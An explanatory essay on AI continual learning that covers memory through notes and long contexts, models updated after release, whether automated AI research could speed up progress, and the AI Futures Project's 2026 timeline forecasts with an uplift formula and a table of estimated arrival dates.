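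A model could also make up for its missing memory by writing notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes combining long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation to achieve something like learning on the job without updating the weights. The results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this can work but depends heavily on what the summaries leave out. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% using its own notes, over a third lower than with its reasoning preserved. Notes covering months of work would have to leave out much more.

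Longer contexts would reduce the need for summaries, but models can become less accurate as a prompt grows. Patel also pointed out that context windows had grown from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023, but hardly at all in the next two years. Amodei called this an engineering problem and suggested that accuracy may suffer when a company trains a model on short contexts and then offers it with long ones. Training on longer contexts would help, but serving them requires a lot of memory, because the key-value cache grows with every token.

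Even a perfect memory might not be enough for a model to do a job, just as a new employee with a transcript of every previous meeting would still lack practice at the work. If the job involves obscure skills far from anything in the model's training, the model may need reinforcement learning on those skills, not just a longer context.

Amodei guessed, with about 50/50 odds, that AI would be able to do the video editor's job within one to three years, and was about 90% confident that the country of geniuses would exist within ten. He also saw a good chance that continual learning would be solved within one or two years, but expected AI to earn trillions of dollars even without it. Patel doubted that AI would change the world that much if it could not learn on the job.

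### Systems that keep training after release

Some companies now update their models far more often than before. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten discussed this in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a podcast episode from September. O'Neill's example was Composer, the model in the programming tool Cursor. According to 张 (Zhang)'s Chinese report on the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Cursor evaluates a new version on internal benchmarks every five hours, releasing it if it is better and discarding it otherwise.

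This improves a shared model, but Patel's biologist needs one that learns from a single laboratory. O'Neill said that several hundred small rounds of such narrow supervised fine-tuning cause catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it causes less forgetting but can add only a little new knowledge.

Millidge described this as a tension between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to keep old ones. A model that keeps training from the same starting point eventually stops improving, so developers have to train a new one. The three researchers expected the interval between new models to shrink from three months to a week, then a day and finally an hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved. This standard is weaker than Patel's, since developers could produce a new model every hour that still had no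 information about one laboratory's slides.

Other companies are trying to make continuous training work. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a method called continual backprop. Engram, a company that works on memory and continual learning, says its models "are always training", according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. These statements describe the companies' aims and do not show that either has matched people's ability to learn on the job.

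If models that keep learning after deployment succeed, they will also affect regulation. Patel (2026) argues in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that safety rules assume a clear boundary between training a model and deploying it. A safety test before release would reveal less about a model that continued to change afterwards.

### Could automated research solve the problem first?

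Patel's estimate of 5 to 10 years assumed that research would continue at roughly its existing pace. One reader commented on the December essay that AI could speed up research before it learned the way people do. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at today's pace, and AI soon automates all programming and helps design experiments, the last 5 to 15 of those years might shrink to 1 to 3.

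The same reader suggested that using many AI agents could make up for poor sample efficiency. Suppose each agent needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a skill. If 20,000 copies collect experience at the same time and the company trains a shared model on all of it, the group could learn the skill 20 times as fast as one person. This works for tasks that thousands of customers have in common. It would not work for winning a war, which was the reader's example, or for one laboratory's slides, because 20,000 agents cannot collect more slides than the laboratory has.

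In December 2025, Patel thought it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to create it. By November 2026, Patel had changed position. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months. Patel also expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put this most of a decade away or more.

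Mathematics was a major reason for the change. AI systems had solved famous problems without any sign that they could ask deep questions or start new branches of the subject. Patel argues that this skill at solving problems is even more useful in AI research, where companies mainly want to know which methods work and can test them. Evidence also came from Anthropic, which reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

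Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still argues that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. But Patel no longer assumes that AI needs these abilities before it can automate AI research. If AI doesn't need them, poor on-the-job learning could delay the automation of ordinary office work without delaying the research that might fix the problem.

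Kokotajlo makes a similar argument. He told Patel in November that it was slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, and that limitations such as data inefficiency would then "melt away relatively quickly". Erdil gave only a 10% to 20% chance that better AI would speed up research that much within three years with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real-world data.

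Others doubt that faster research will produce the kind of discovery needed. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at some kinds of engineering in a few years. That would make experiments far easier but, in Lambert's view, would not make models "dramatically different in nature". O'Neill raised the possibility that further progress requires a fundamentally new method that today's AI cannot invent. The main question is whether continual learning will come from many small, testable improvements or from a new idea. AI is already good at making small, testable improvements, but the evidence that it can produce the new idea is much weaker.

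### What the AI Futures Project's forecasts measure

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts several times in 2026, and the main inputs it describes do not include a direct measure of in-context or continual learning. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covered the "automated coder", AI that a leading company would give up all its human programmers to keep. The group estimated when such AI would arrive using a model based on METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI can complete. Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

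In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two inputs, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at these companies. The forecasters preferred it to task length, for which the threshold is unclear. They assume that the part of the uplift above 1 keeps doubling:

u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is the present uplift, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast today and d is six months, the part above 1 doubles twice in a year, from 0.5 to 2, which would make programmers three times as fast.

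The November update moved the forecasts much further. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November had been below 4% even in the forecast with the fastest progress.

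One forecast used several methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers.

| Method | Main input | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent rate of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | How much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
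| Uplift per unit of capability | How much more each gain on a capability index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Assumed feedback from AI research to better AI | Sometime in 2027 |
| The group's full model | Only the simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The forecasts reflect how quickly a model learns from examples and how long it retains what it learns only indirectly, because none of these inputs isolates either ability. An agent that forgets what it learned about a company's code last week, for example, will probably speed up the programmers less, which would lower the measured uplift. So the forecasters don't have to decide whether Patel or Amodei is right about context, as long as the trends they extrapolate continue.

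The question is harder to avoid for their second milestone, AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Such AI would have to do the jobs of Patel's video editors as well as those of AI researchers. The forecast therefore implies a substantial chance that in-context learning, continual learning or some replacement for them will be good enough for such jobs by the end of 2027.
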